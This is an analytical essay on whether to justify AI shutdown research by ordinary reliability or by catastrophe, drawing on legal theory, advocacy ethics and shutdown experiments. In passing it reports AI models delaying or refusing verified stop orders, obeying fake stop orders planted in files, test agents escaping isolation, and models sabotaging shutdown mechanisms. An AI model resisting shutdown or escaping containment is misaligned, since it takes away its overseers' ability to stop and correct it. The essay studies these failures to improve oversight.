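# Arguing for AI shutdown research on grounds of reliability rather than catastrophe

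## What shutdown research covers and the two ways to argue for it

Shutdown research is the study of how people can stop an AI system that is already running and make sure that it stays stopped. Engineers, machine-learning researchers and lawyers all contribute to it. Any arrangement for stopping an AI system is called an off switch, or a "kill switch" in newspapers and draft laws, though it is rarely an actual switch. Advocates defend the research in two ways. Some argue that advanced AI could cause mass death or slip out of human control, and that people will need a way to stop it. Others argue, without appealing to catastrophe, that a system which spends money or controls equipment should stop when told to, as any machine should. Someone who fears catastrophe may still argue only from reliability, hoping to persuade regulators, companies, funders and AI ethics researchers who distrust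 talk of extinction.

Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes an AI agent as an AI model plus a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools and decides what actions the agent can take. Suppose a food wholesaler uses an agent to keep its shelves full. The agent can place orders and move money to pay for them, but its instructions limit it to approved suppliers and one bank account. One evening it starts ordering from an unapproved supplier, and when the purchasing account runs low, it transfers money into it from payroll. A clerk notices and wants the agent to stop.

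### Capability, compliance and authority

The wholesaler's *shutdown capability* is its technical means of stopping the agent: ending the program that runs it, cutting its connection to the bank, and revoking its passwords and permissions. Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop* that these measures can work because a model only emits a request for a payment. A conventional program carries out the request, and conventional measures can stop that program whatever the model produces. Research on capability is therefore mostly software and security engineering, and much of it involves keeping records of which agent is running, where, and with whose permissions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and their agents, however, describes cases in which people could not halt an agent through the interface they used to direct it and finally stopped it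 with a physical or administrative control.

Companies can already buy some shutdown tools. The security firm CrowdStrike sells an "AI Kill Switch" that it says terminates an agent, blocks it from restarting and cuts its network access (Cybernews, *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*). Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security firm, told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop.

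*Shutdown compliance* is a property of the agent: a disposition not to resist, evade or manipulate a decision to stop it. The clerk will probably begin by typing "stop" into a chat window, and whether that works depends on the model. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted an order to stop partway through recorded coding sessions and noted whether the model stopped, delayed, refused or carried on. They also gave the model a way to tell real orders from forgeries by checking their digital signatures. Across 63,000 tests on seven 2026 models, the rate of non-compliance ranged from 0.8% to 3.6% depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B. Some models confirmed that an order was genuine and still did not stop. One of them, Kimi K3, put off a scheduled shutdown, giving as its reason that it had not yet submitted a finished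 repair. Little was at stake in these tests, and a model's stated reason does not establish why it acted, but a similar delay could harm a clerk trying to stop an agent that is emptying the payroll account.

*Shutdown authority* is the legal or organisational power to order the stop. The clerk may have it, or only the finance director, and at some point the bank or a regulator may have it too. Deciding who has it is work for lawyers and for whoever writes the company's procedures. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms, and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 that he kept. That figure probably overstates how often people fail to stop a system in time, because a database of harms will hold few of the cases that somebody caught early. Where someone could have stopped the system and nobody did, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional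 for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal scheme for agents, distinguishes deleting an agent's login, which removes its access, from revoking its authority, which settles the legal position of orders it has already placed and of any it attempts later.

Authority and compliance also overlap within the agent, because it has to work out whose orders to obey. In a further experiment without the signature check, Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop orders in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fake orders, and Qwen stopped for none. If an agent obeys every stop order, a stranger can switch it off by putting one in a file it reads, such as an invoice.

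A company that controls the harness can do without the agent's compliance only if its controls hold against the agent. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents that were supposed to stay offline, but they found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to an investigation cited by Homeland Security Newswire. OpenAI says that these were research systems with reduced safeguards, and they evaded isolation, not an order to stop. A purchasing agent under normal safeguards is a much milder case. Even so, the episode makes it hard to treat control of the harness as a complete substitute for compliance.

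### Why stopping takes more than cutting the power

Suppose the clerk reaches the IT department and someone ends the program. The agent's work may still continue, because it may have handed a delivery negotiation to a second agent or scheduled a payment for midnight. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) discusses agents under test, but the same problems arise here. Stopping an agent can even set off new activity if another program starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent.

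Lu's remedy, "coordinated shutdown", begins long before an emergency, with the operator recording everything the agent starts or delegates in a place where the agent cannot alter the record. To shut the agent down, the operator first disables any task set to start if the agent goes silent, then stops the agent, cancels running and pending work, switches off schedules and revokes access. A separate checker then looks for anything still running. These steps cannot undo effects outside the operator's control, such as a payment that has already reached another firm, which only that firm can return.

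The goal is a *safe state*, a condition in which the stopped system and whatever depends on it do no further harm. Perez compares the problem to shutting down a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can release heat and pressure that the running process controls, so trained operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. Similarly, if the wholesaler stops its agent and nothing else orders milk, the schools it supplies go short on Monday. Somebody or something has to take over the ordering before the agent stops, or the company has to stop only part of the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* provides for narrowing an agent's permissions where full termination would cause significant loss. For example, the wholesaler could remove the agent's access to payroll and let it keep placing routine orders.

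Shutting down a model causes more disruption when more people depend on it. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, written while several kill-switch bills were before the US Congress, McEachran (2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world. Perez describes a smaller disruption in June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July.

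Copies create the opposite difficulty, because a stop may not reach all of them. When the wholesaler stops its agent, the same model keeps running for other customers, which is usually what everyone wants. But if the fault is in the model, the wholesaler cannot withdraw it, and the developer can withdraw it only from machines whose access it controls. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as Qwen's developer did with the 27B model that Biyani and colleagues tested. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running the model even if the developer withdraws it.

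### The two arguments

A *catastrophe premise* is a claim that advanced AI could cause mass death, loss of human control or extinction, used as a reason for a measure. The argument that relies on one runs roughly like this:

1. Developers are building agents that pursue goals for longer and longer without supervision, and companies are putting them to work.
2. Training does not reliably give such an agent the goals that its designers intended.
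3. For almost any goal, an agent achieves more if it keeps running, so a capable enough agent has a reason to resist being stopped.
4. An agent far more capable than today's that resisted successfully could cause a catastrophe.
5. Present methods would not stop it, and research done in advance could produce methods that would.

So people should do the research before such agents exist, since there may be no second attempt. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) summarises the literature behind much of this argument. That literature supports the claim about unintended goals with examples from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward and sometimes learns to collect the reward without doing the job. The claim about resistance rests mainly on theory, though Perez also lists experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

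Without the catastrophe premise, the argument becomes:

1. Companies are putting agents to work on real accounts and equipment with little supervision.
2. Some of these agents will act outside their instructions, whether through a badly learned goal, a software fault or a fraudster's message.
3. While such an agent runs, losses mount, and its operator owes customers and third parties reasonable care to limit them.
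4. Present methods of stopping agents fail often enough to matter.
5. Research can improve those methods for less than the losses it would prevent.

So people should do shutdown research, as they would for brakes or circuit breakers. Homeland Security Newswire makes nearly this case to defence buyers. It reports that researchers at leading AI companies fear a loss of control and calls their long-term predictions contested, but says buyers "need not resolve that debate" to ask whether today's agents stop under pressure.

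Both arguments hold only if agents are used with little supervision, sometimes go wrong, and are hard to stop with present methods, and if research can help. They differ on how large the harm could be and why an agent might fail to stop. Someone arguing from reliability can treat non-compliance as a defect to measure and repair, whatever its cause, while someone arguing from catastrophe expects non-compliance to get worse as agents grow more capable, unless researchers find a way to prevent it.

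Biyani and colleagues' results do not show which of these expectations is right. The worst performer was Qwen, a fairly small model, while four leading commercial models stayed at or below 1.1% on both sets of benchmark tasks. This looks like a defect that better training removes. But more capable models may also be better at recognising a test, a worry the researchers raise themselves. When they removed the signature check, one of those four models, Anthropic's Fable 5, went from 0% to 23% on one benchmark. Perhaps this was sensible, since it could no longer verify who was giving the order.

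People who accept only one of the arguments can still back the same budget or contract clause. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement.

### Reason, scope and test

*Reliability framing* means arguing for shutdown research on the basis of ordinary failures, costs and duties of care, without relying on claims about catastrophe. Adopting it can change the reason given for the work, its scope, or the test for success, and these changes are easy to confuse.

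The same shutdown test can be justified on grounds of reliability or catastrophe. For example, a wholesaler's director approves money for a stand-down drill, in which the company tells its AI agent to stop and then checks that the agent has lost its access and is doing nothing. The memo cites the cost of stray orders, but the drill would have been the same if the memo had cited the danger that future agents will escape control.

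The reliability argument supports some shutdown research better than the rest. A company worried about stray orders from its AI purchasing agent will pay for task records and revocable passwords. It has little reason to pay for work on corrigibility, the property of a system that accepts correction and shutdown even when resisting would serve its goals better, because the agent doesn't pose that problem.

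The standard for success can also differ. A service manager may be satisfied if 99 of 100 stop orders take effect, and the 0.8% in Biyani and colleagues' easiest setting meets that standard. An average over coding tasks is of little use to someone who fears a single successful act of resistance by a much more capable system. That person wants to know what the agent does in the rare case where stopping would most interfere with its goals, and whether it does the same when it has no reason to suspect a test.

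Strictly speaking, framing changes only the reason given for the research. An advocate could rewrite the memo and leave the research programme alone. Critics who fear safety-washing, the presentation of work or products as a greater gain in safety than they are, object mainly to a weak test. The complaint that reliability framing drops the hardest technical problems is about scope. The remaining objection to changing only the reason is that it may be less than candid if the advocate leaves out their real motive. Scope and test may well change with the reason in practice, because funders tend to pay for what they have been persuaded of, but this needs evidence because it does not follow from the framing itself.

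A well-known precedent for this strategy is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Amodei, Olah and colleagues wrote for machine-learning researchers when public discussion of AI accidents dwelt on superintelligence. They argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They preferred practical problems with current techniques, which they illustrated with an office cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit the paper with setting the field's early technical agenda, so avoiding extreme scenarios did not prevent it from being influential. However, shutdown was not among its five problems. The paper mentions it in a parenthesis, as "an interesting problem in its own right", when discussing one possible remedy for side effects. The framing may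 not be the reason, since other researchers were already working on shutdown. A later reply, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), compared three of the five problems with real-world cases to look for what the framework missed. Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, no longer limits himself to practical accidents. Cybernews quotes him as saying that swarms of rogue agents could "take over the entire internet" within six to twelve months.

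The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that research argued for on grounds of reliability still counts as AI safety. On their definition, a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, and they reject any sharp disciplinary boundary between catastrophic harms and the rest. Much technical work applies to harms of any size. For example, a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, the contents of its training text. This gives advocates a principled defence of arguing from reliability. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. That definition would exclude theoretical work on whether agents have reasons to seek power, and would neglect harms from autonomous agents, for which they see no analogue in traditional safety engineering. Developers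 could then profess a commitment to safety while ignoring problems critical to it. An advocate who cites them in support of the reliability argument has to accept their objection to narrowing the field.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own argument is weaker in practice than in principle. A research community that ranks projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent will, almost by definition, prevent more harm than one that ranks them some other way. It is much less clear that real funders would rank projects this way if nobody mentioned catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophic harms would compete on its merits, and they suspect it would not rank above other work. Someone who argues from reliability only as a tactic believes it would, and so has more to lose if the research narrows to what the reliability argument supports.

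## Agreeing on an off switch without agreeing on why

Someone who fears catastrophe but argues only from reliability has made a choice about strategy. The reasoning behind it runs roughly like this:

1. Shutdown research is worth paying for even if advanced AI never threatens a catastrophe.
2. Some people whose support matters reject the catastrophe premise, or distrust those who hold it.
3. If advocates leave the premise out, those people no longer have a reason to object.
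4. The research or rule that they then support is the same one that the advocates wanted.

So advocates should leave the catastrophe premise out. How well this works depends on the audience and the proposed measure. All four steps may hold for a bank's risk officer who hears a case for revocable passwords, while only the second may hold for an AI ethics researcher who hears a case for corrigibility. Even where every step holds, the advocate may be misleading the person they persuade.

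### Sunstein's idea and its use in AI policy

The theory behind the strategy comes from law. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) describes how people in legal disputes agree on a result and a fairly narrow reason for it, while leaving the fundamental principle open. Two judges might agree, for example, that a factory owes its neighbour damages because it broke the terms of its permit, though one thinks that law exists to increase welfare and the other that it exists to protect rights. Sunstein observes that when people cannot agree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. He regards this as a source of social stability and a way for people with deep disagreements to show each other respect. His lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* extend the idea beyond the courts to democratic discussion.

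The political philosopher John Rawls had a related idea, the "overlapping consensus". Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) explains it with the example of Catholics and secular humanists who accept the same principles of justice for different reasons. Rawls's citizens agree on general principles, whereas the people in Sunstein's legal disputes agree on particular results. In the later *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), Sunstein also describes agreements on abstract formulations such as "freedom of speech", which matter when people are writing a constitution. "AI systems should have an off switch" is an agreement of this abstract sort. People can endorse it while wanting different particular rules, such as one requiring that the wholesaler be able to revoke its purchasing agent's bank access within a minute and test this every quarter.

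Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement to AI policy, where researchers were split between those worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those worried about far more capable future systems. They argue that such an agreement suits a divided community when the disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. In 2003 a public quarrel between the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left outsiders with a caricature of the field, and Stix and Maas think researchers lost a chance to influence policy as a result. They contrast this with the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s, who held to a common set of concrete goals and helped to bring about the treaty of 1972. If AI researchers quarrel in public, policymakers may start to treat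 them as rival interest groups.

Stix and Maas suggest four areas for agreement: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military uses of AI, disinformation, and technology that manipulates people. An off switch is not on the list, but it seems to fit, because nobody is close to settling how likely catastrophe is and companies already give agents access to their accounts. Urgency is harder to establish, because advocates who argue only from reliability have given up the claim that there may be no second chance. They have to show that ordinary losses make the matter urgent. Stix and Maas concede a similar weakness in their own proposal, which assumes that AI policy is urgent when others may think it can wait.

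### Whether ordinary failures are reason enough

One way to check whether a measure depends on the catastrophe premise is to ask whether its advocate would still recommend it after learning for certain that no AI system could ever cause a catastrophe. They would still recommend the wholesaler's stand-down drill, because it takes an afternoon and a few stray orders could cost much more than that time is worth. They probably wouldn't recommend ten years of theoretical work on corrigibility in agents far more capable than today's.

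Suppose a research programme costs $10 million and would prevent $4 million of ordinary losses. Reliability alone does not justify the expense. An advocate who also believes that the programme would cut the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by one in 10,000 values that reduction at a further $100 million, and so thinks the programme well worth funding. In general, reliability justifies a programme only if the ordinary savings *S* exceed the cost *C*. The advocate supports it if *S* + *pD* exceeds *C*, where *p* is the reduction in the probability of disaster and *D* is the damage the disaster would do. If *C* lies between *S* and *S* + *pD*, the advocate wants the programme but cannot honestly defend it on grounds of reliability alone.

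Advocates can reply that they will ask for the less demanding measures now and argue for the rest separately. That preserves the premise only for the less demanding measures. They will still have to argue for the others on grounds of catastrophe, perhaps to the same audience.

People who argue for shutdown research on grounds of reliability can at least point to a good deal of safety research that never needed a catastrophe premise. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) set out to document it in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They were responding to a habit of treating AI safety as the prevention of extinction. They think this habit could exclude researchers who care about safety but approach it differently, give the public the impression that the field deals with nothing else, and lead people who disbelieve the predictions of extinction to resist safety measures too.

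To find out what safety researchers work on, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two indexes of mainly peer-reviewed research. A paper qualified if its title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, from design to decommissioning. The search closed on 1 November 2023 and returned 2,666 papers. They added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, then discarded any that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use. They grouped the remaining 383 under eight kinds of risk.

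The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, where systems fail on corrupted or unusual data. Poor monitoring and badly specified requirements came next. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the older work of making aircraft, medicines and software safe. Their search terms partly determined this result, because a search for the word "robust" will find many papers about robustness to noise. They acknowledge leaving out most preprints and the online forums where alignment researchers discuss much of their work. The review therefore shows that plenty of safety research doesn't rely on the catastrophe premise, but it can't be used to estimate what share of the field this is.

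The result is less encouraging for shutdown, because the review has no category for stopping a running system. The closest topic, corrigibility, is in the smallest of the eight groups, along with the few papers that discuss extinction directly. Ordinary safety engineering had apparently produced little work by late 2023 on whether an AI system would obey an order to stop.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also did not test the three drawbacks, since counting papers cannot show how readers react to the word "extinction". They recommend a field with room for several motives. They explicitly say that existential risk remains a significant subject, so they only partly support an advocate who would rather not mention it.

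### The quarrel between AI ethics and alignment researchers

AI ethics researchers study discrimination, surveillance and other harms that AI is already causing. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, and many of them fear that AI could cause human extinction. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a running dispute between people with these two sets of concerns, carried out on social media, at conferences, in preprints and through public wagers.

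The ethics researchers' main complaint is that alignment researchers concentrate on unlikely but enormous dangers, and so draw talent, money and attention away from harms that already fall hardest on marginalised communities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls this the "distraction argument". Critics also find the evidence weak. Stix and Maas explain that researchers differ over how much uncertainty they will accept before acting, and over whether the failures of today's systems are small-scale versions of what a far more capable system would do or no guide to it at all. Science fiction also popularised the idea of extinction by AI before researchers took it seriously, and Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, think that this put some academics off.

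Critics also complain that AI companies benefit from warnings of catastrophe. A company that warns its products are dangerously powerful is also advertising them, and large companies can afford to comply with strict rules more easily than small rivals can. According to *Measuring the Machine*, money and rivalry help drive the dispute, though blaming them for all of it would be simplistic. Alignment researchers complain in turn that ethics researchers criticise whole social systems in ways that engineers can rarely act on.

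People also disagree about how deep the divide is. Stix and Maas think the differences may be overstated and that believing in a divide can help to create one. Advocates can also misjudge their audience. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recalls a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official was much more worried that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might wipe everyone out, and said this could start within three years. Some people certainly do reject the catastrophe premise, but advocates need to know who they are before planning around them.

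Leaving out the premise satisfies someone whose only complaint is weak evidence, because the proposal no longer depends on the claim they doubt. It doesn't resolve the complaint about diverted money, since a foundation that pays for research on stopping purchasing agents is still not spending that money on the problem of biased hiring software. The complaint that the research benefits companies may even get stronger, since a company can sell the resulting off switch or use it in its publicity. Distrust of the advocates also remains. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh observe that people connect AI safety with effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with given resources, and with longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously, both of which have attracted substantial criticism. A researcher who distrusts these movements will want to know who is paying for the work,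 whatever the proposal's stated reasons.

Advocates can answer that removing one objection is enough to win over people who had no other objection. The number of such people could be estimated from surveys and the record of lobbying.

Soares thinks that leaving out extinction invites a different objection. His example is SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and the need for strong measures against it. By his description, the final bill more or less asked companies for annual safety reports. He was not surprised when politicians such as J.D. Vance described AI regulation as a way to protect established companies from competition. In his view, the request looked "fishy" because people who expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports. A friend of his who had helped to draft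 the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares admits that the veto fits both accounts.

In the comments on *A case for courage*, one reader asked which of the bill's opponents a tougher version would have won over. Soares replied that, as far as he could remember, he had expected a more explicit bill to be less likely to pass but better for public debate. That is a large concession if the aim is to get a particular rule adopted. His better evidence comes from seeking endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, without softening its message. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised the book strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, and endorsing a book does not commit anyone to a rule or a budget.

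Another commenter had spent about a year at PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, and had tried to recruit people on grounds other than the risk of extinction. The organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody acted on it. The commenter was not sure why.

### Whether it is the same off switch

An ethics researcher could want an off switch for good reasons that have nothing to do with agents resisting shutdown. Stix and Maas mention the pushback against discriminatory algorithms in the UK's visa selection process. If such a program wrongly marks an applicant as suspicious, shutdown compliance is irrelevant because the program will not resist, and shutdown capability is trivial because an official could turn it off in a minute. But the applicant has no way to find out that a program judged her,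 contest the result, or make the ministry withdraw the program and answer for its earlier decisions. She needs shutdown authority, or a way to reach someone who has it.

The alignment researcher worries about the opposite case, in which people have every right to stop an agent but it finds a way to carry on. *Mind the Gap!* says that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. It also looks for common ground by pairing accountability, a concern of ethics researchers, with "scalable oversight", the alignment researchers' term for supervising systems too complex for people to check unaided. Both concern reliable human supervision, but a company can supervise its system closely without answering to anyone outside. That might satisfy the alignment researcher, but the visa applicant would be no better off.

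In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI uses the same word for something much larger. It asks governments and AI companies to install an "off-switch", meaning international controls on computing power that would let them halt dangerous AI development. These controls would not help the visa applicant, nor would they stop the wholesaler's agent, because it has already been built.

All these people could therefore meet and unanimously support off switches without agreeing on a single rule. Stix and Maas regard this as the worst outcome for an incompletely theorised agreement, because a vague agreement discourages people from arguing about principles without giving them a policy. They advise tying the agreement to a concrete measure, much as the people Sunstein describes move from abstractions to particulars.

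Some measures would suit everyone, such as a register in which an organisation lists the AI systems it runs, what each may do and who can order it to stop. The clerk could use it to find the purchasing agent, the visa applicant could find someone to challenge, and the alignment researcher could check what was still running after a test. Requiring organisations to rehearse shutdowns and publish the results would also help all three. But the applicant would want a right to trigger a review, and the researcher would want a rehearsal in which the agent has a strong reason to resist. The wholesaler's losses give no reason for either addition, so an advocate who drafts the rule with only reliability in mind will probably leave both out.

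Critch and Krueger are more hopeful about the overlap. They examine 29 research directions for their bearing on human extinction, including one on shutdown methods that generalise. They observe that most work of this kind also applies to smaller problems of safety and ethics, and that researchers tend to explain it in terms of those problems. They call this "a feature, not a bug", because problems with present-day analogues give people with different concerns something to work on together. But they warn that a technique that works on today's systems and fails on more powerful ones could give a false sense of security and cause existential safety problems later. So two people can agree on a shutdown method now and later find that it serves only one of them, since their agreement can't settle the technical question of whether it will keep working.

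Another drawback of agreeing early, Stix and Maas point out, is that two communities may cut short a conversation that would have led both to prefer a different policy. Ethics and alignment researchers might find, for instance, that both want someone outside the company to have the power to order a stop, but they are unlikely to discover this if one side keeps quiet about what it fears. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) supports having the conversation. It mapped 3,555 papers, roughly representing the two communities, and found several research problems that they share. It recommends "critical bridging" built on those problems, rather than confrontation, disengagement or coexistence in separate compartments. An advocate who argues from reliability and hides a fear of catastrophe may appear to be doing this, but the other community has not heard what divides them.

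### Giving a sufficient reason and hiding the main one

Suppose a consultant recommends the stand-down drill to the wholesaler's director because stray orders cost money. She believes what she tells him, he can check her figures, and she would recommend the drill even if she thought catastrophe impossible. But she works on shutdown mainly because she fears human extinction, and she does not mention this. So far she has given a sufficient reason that is not her main one, as people do when they choose the argument most likely to matter to the listener. She starts concealing her main reason if she tries to keep the director from learning it, for example by telling him she has no time for talk of extinction, or by mentioning only stray orders when he asks directly about her motives.

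Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour set a stricter standard in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. On their definition, people lie whenever they hide their beliefs in ways that predictably lead others to believe something false. They are writing about people who privately think that work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most tasks, should stop, but who publicly promote milder measures, such as companies' own policies on when to stop scaling up their models. Leahy and Alfour think this is wrong whatever its results. They also think it does harm, because everyone who keeps quiet makes the view look rarer than it is and makes it harder for others to express. They report often being told that they are a minority voice, although by their account many people in AI safety agree with them in private.

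In the main reply to Leahy and Alfour, a reader objected that hiding a belief may be misleading but is not what most people call a lie. The reader added that promoting a second-best policy is not dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more feasible, provided they do not misstate their preference elsewhere. Others doubted that the hidden belief was as common as Leahy and Alfour suppose. One commenter thought that many of the people they attack expect measures short of a pause to bring the risk below 10%, and so are not hiding a belief when they publicly support those measures.

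A longer comment on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* describes the closest parallel to reliability framing. Its writer had talked to policy advocates who warn officials that AI could help people make biological weapons. The advocates believe this warning, but the writer guesses that many of them worry more about AI taking control and talk about bioweapons because officials will take that danger more seriously. The writer does not call this lying, since people in politics leave out much of what they believe, though an advocate who gave a falsely reassuring answer to a direct question would be lying. But the writer is troubled that officials who could act on the risk of AI taking control may never hear about it from the advisers who believe in it.

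Asking people directly does not always reveal what they believe. Another commenter described a US Senate hearing at which a senator asked a policy expert how risky AGI was and how soon it might matter. The expert said he did not know, but that standards, audits and oversight of computing power were worth having either way. The commenter thought the expert had misrepresented his own beliefs, while someone else called it a stretch to describe "I don't know" as a lie. If the expert really was unsure, he answered honestly and gave good examples of measures that do not depend on the disputed premise, but if he was privately alarmed, his answer misled the senator.

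In *On Lies and Liars*, one of the two writers answers the objection about omission by widening the definition of lying to cover any "anti-information", meaning anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about the speaker's beliefs. The writer accepts some lies as justified, such as those that protect a friend from a murderer or keep one's private life private, but wants extremely high standards where extinction is at stake.

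Researchers have defined dishonesty in ways that avoid the argument over the word "lie". Huppert and Levine, quoted by Chicago Booth, define it as "communicating in a way that fosters false beliefs in others". By that standard, the consultant's honesty depends on what the director believes after reading her memo. She has fostered no false belief about her motives if he has given them no thought, but she has if he takes her for a fellow sceptic and she encourages it.

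The philosophers Nick Laskowski and Nathan Robert Howard propose instead that acting honestly means "pursuing an activity according to rules you're entrusted to follow" (summarised in the University of Maryland's *Nick in Political Philosophy*, 2026). Silence about extinction risk would then be honest in some jobs and dishonest in others. A vendor selling stand-down drills has no duty to volunteer her views on extinction, but an adviser whom an official trusts to name the most serious dangers does, and so does a researcher whose grant application asks what the work is for. Reliability framing therefore seems easiest to defend in commercial and engineering settings, and hardest in expert advice to governments.

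MIRI is blunt as a matter of policy, for three reasons. Many organisations already put out a milder message, though many of their staff privately agree with MIRI. Audiences know when someone is manipulating them. And MIRI wants governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, which it thinks they will do only if they understand that the alternative is everyone's death. The third reason matters little to an advocate who wants a rule on revocable passwords, because officials can see the point of that rule without believing that AI will kill everyone. MIRI accepts that it may lose some invitations in the short term and expects to keep its reputation for straight talk. A sceptic commenting on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* attacks MIRI's forecasting record but begins by praising its honesty. *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) argues that people who join AI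 companies hoping to make them safer, but privately prefer a ban on AGI, should be candid too.

### If allies discover the other motive

An advocate who stays silent about their views should expect allies to find out. Advocates' other writing is often public, as are the forums where they debate whether to hide their views. How much trust the advocate loses probably depends on how much the ally had accepted without checking.

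The wholesaler's director approved the drill because of stray orders. He may think the consultant odd when he comes across her essay on extinction, but the figures are just as good as before. An ethics researcher who joined a shared programme on withdrawing harmful systems is in a worse position. She relied on her partners to choose projects for the purpose they had agreed on, and learning that they had another motive gives her reason to look again at every choice they made. She may wonder why the money went to tests on resistant agents when there was still no complaints procedure. There may be an innocent answer, but she will find it harder to believe, because the discovery fits what she already suspected about diverted resources. Stix and Maas call incompletely theorised agreements brittle for a related reason, which is that people who have never examined their disagreement cannot tell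 where the agreement will break down.

Soares expects officials to react badly as well. In the comments on *A case for courage*, he argues that advisers who talk only about milder risks use up credibility they will need later. If they return the next year to say that everyone is on course to die, they may exasperate the people they advise. This is a prediction, and speaking up can backfire too. A commenter on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* had heard second-hand of someone in Washington who lost standing by admitting to serious concern about superintelligence. It is unclear from the anecdote whether colleagues objected to the belief or to not having heard it before.

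Some of the damage would fall on other people. An engineer who works on shutdown only because she dislikes outages would have to persuade suspicious colleagues that she has no other motive. She is the kind of researcher Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want the field to welcome.

Disclosure does little harm by comparison. The consultant could add a sentence to her memo saying that she also worries about much larger dangers and that the case for the drill does not depend on them. Critch and Krueger go further by putting existential safety in their title, yet they still hope for collaboration with people who work on present-day safety and ethics. With the extra sentence, both sides know that they support the same measure for different reasons. The consultant will lose some readers who distrust anyone with her fears, but if she keeps quiet, she will lose their support when they find out.

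## Evidence on which audiences the reliability argument wins

The evidence that leaving out the catastrophe premise wins support differs by audience. Researchers have run experiments on how the public responds to warnings about AI. Evidence about lawmakers comes mostly from campaigners, and the claim that companies will respond is mostly inferred from what they stand to lose. The audiences can also offer different kinds of support. A member of the public can sign a petition, while the wholesaler's director can approve a budget.

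### The public

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared 18 messages about AI to learn which would make people likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people in the United States each answered 15 online questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, while those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

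This is good evidence against leading with extinction when addressing the American public, but weak evidence for leading with reliability, because none of the six themes was reliability or shutdown. Ordinary harms did not consistently outscore catastrophic ones, since weapons of mass destruction scored higher than both inequality and mental health. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly worded message can change the ranking. The mental health average was pulled down by a badly received message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme scored about zero, which means that respondents picked its messages as best and as worst about equally often.

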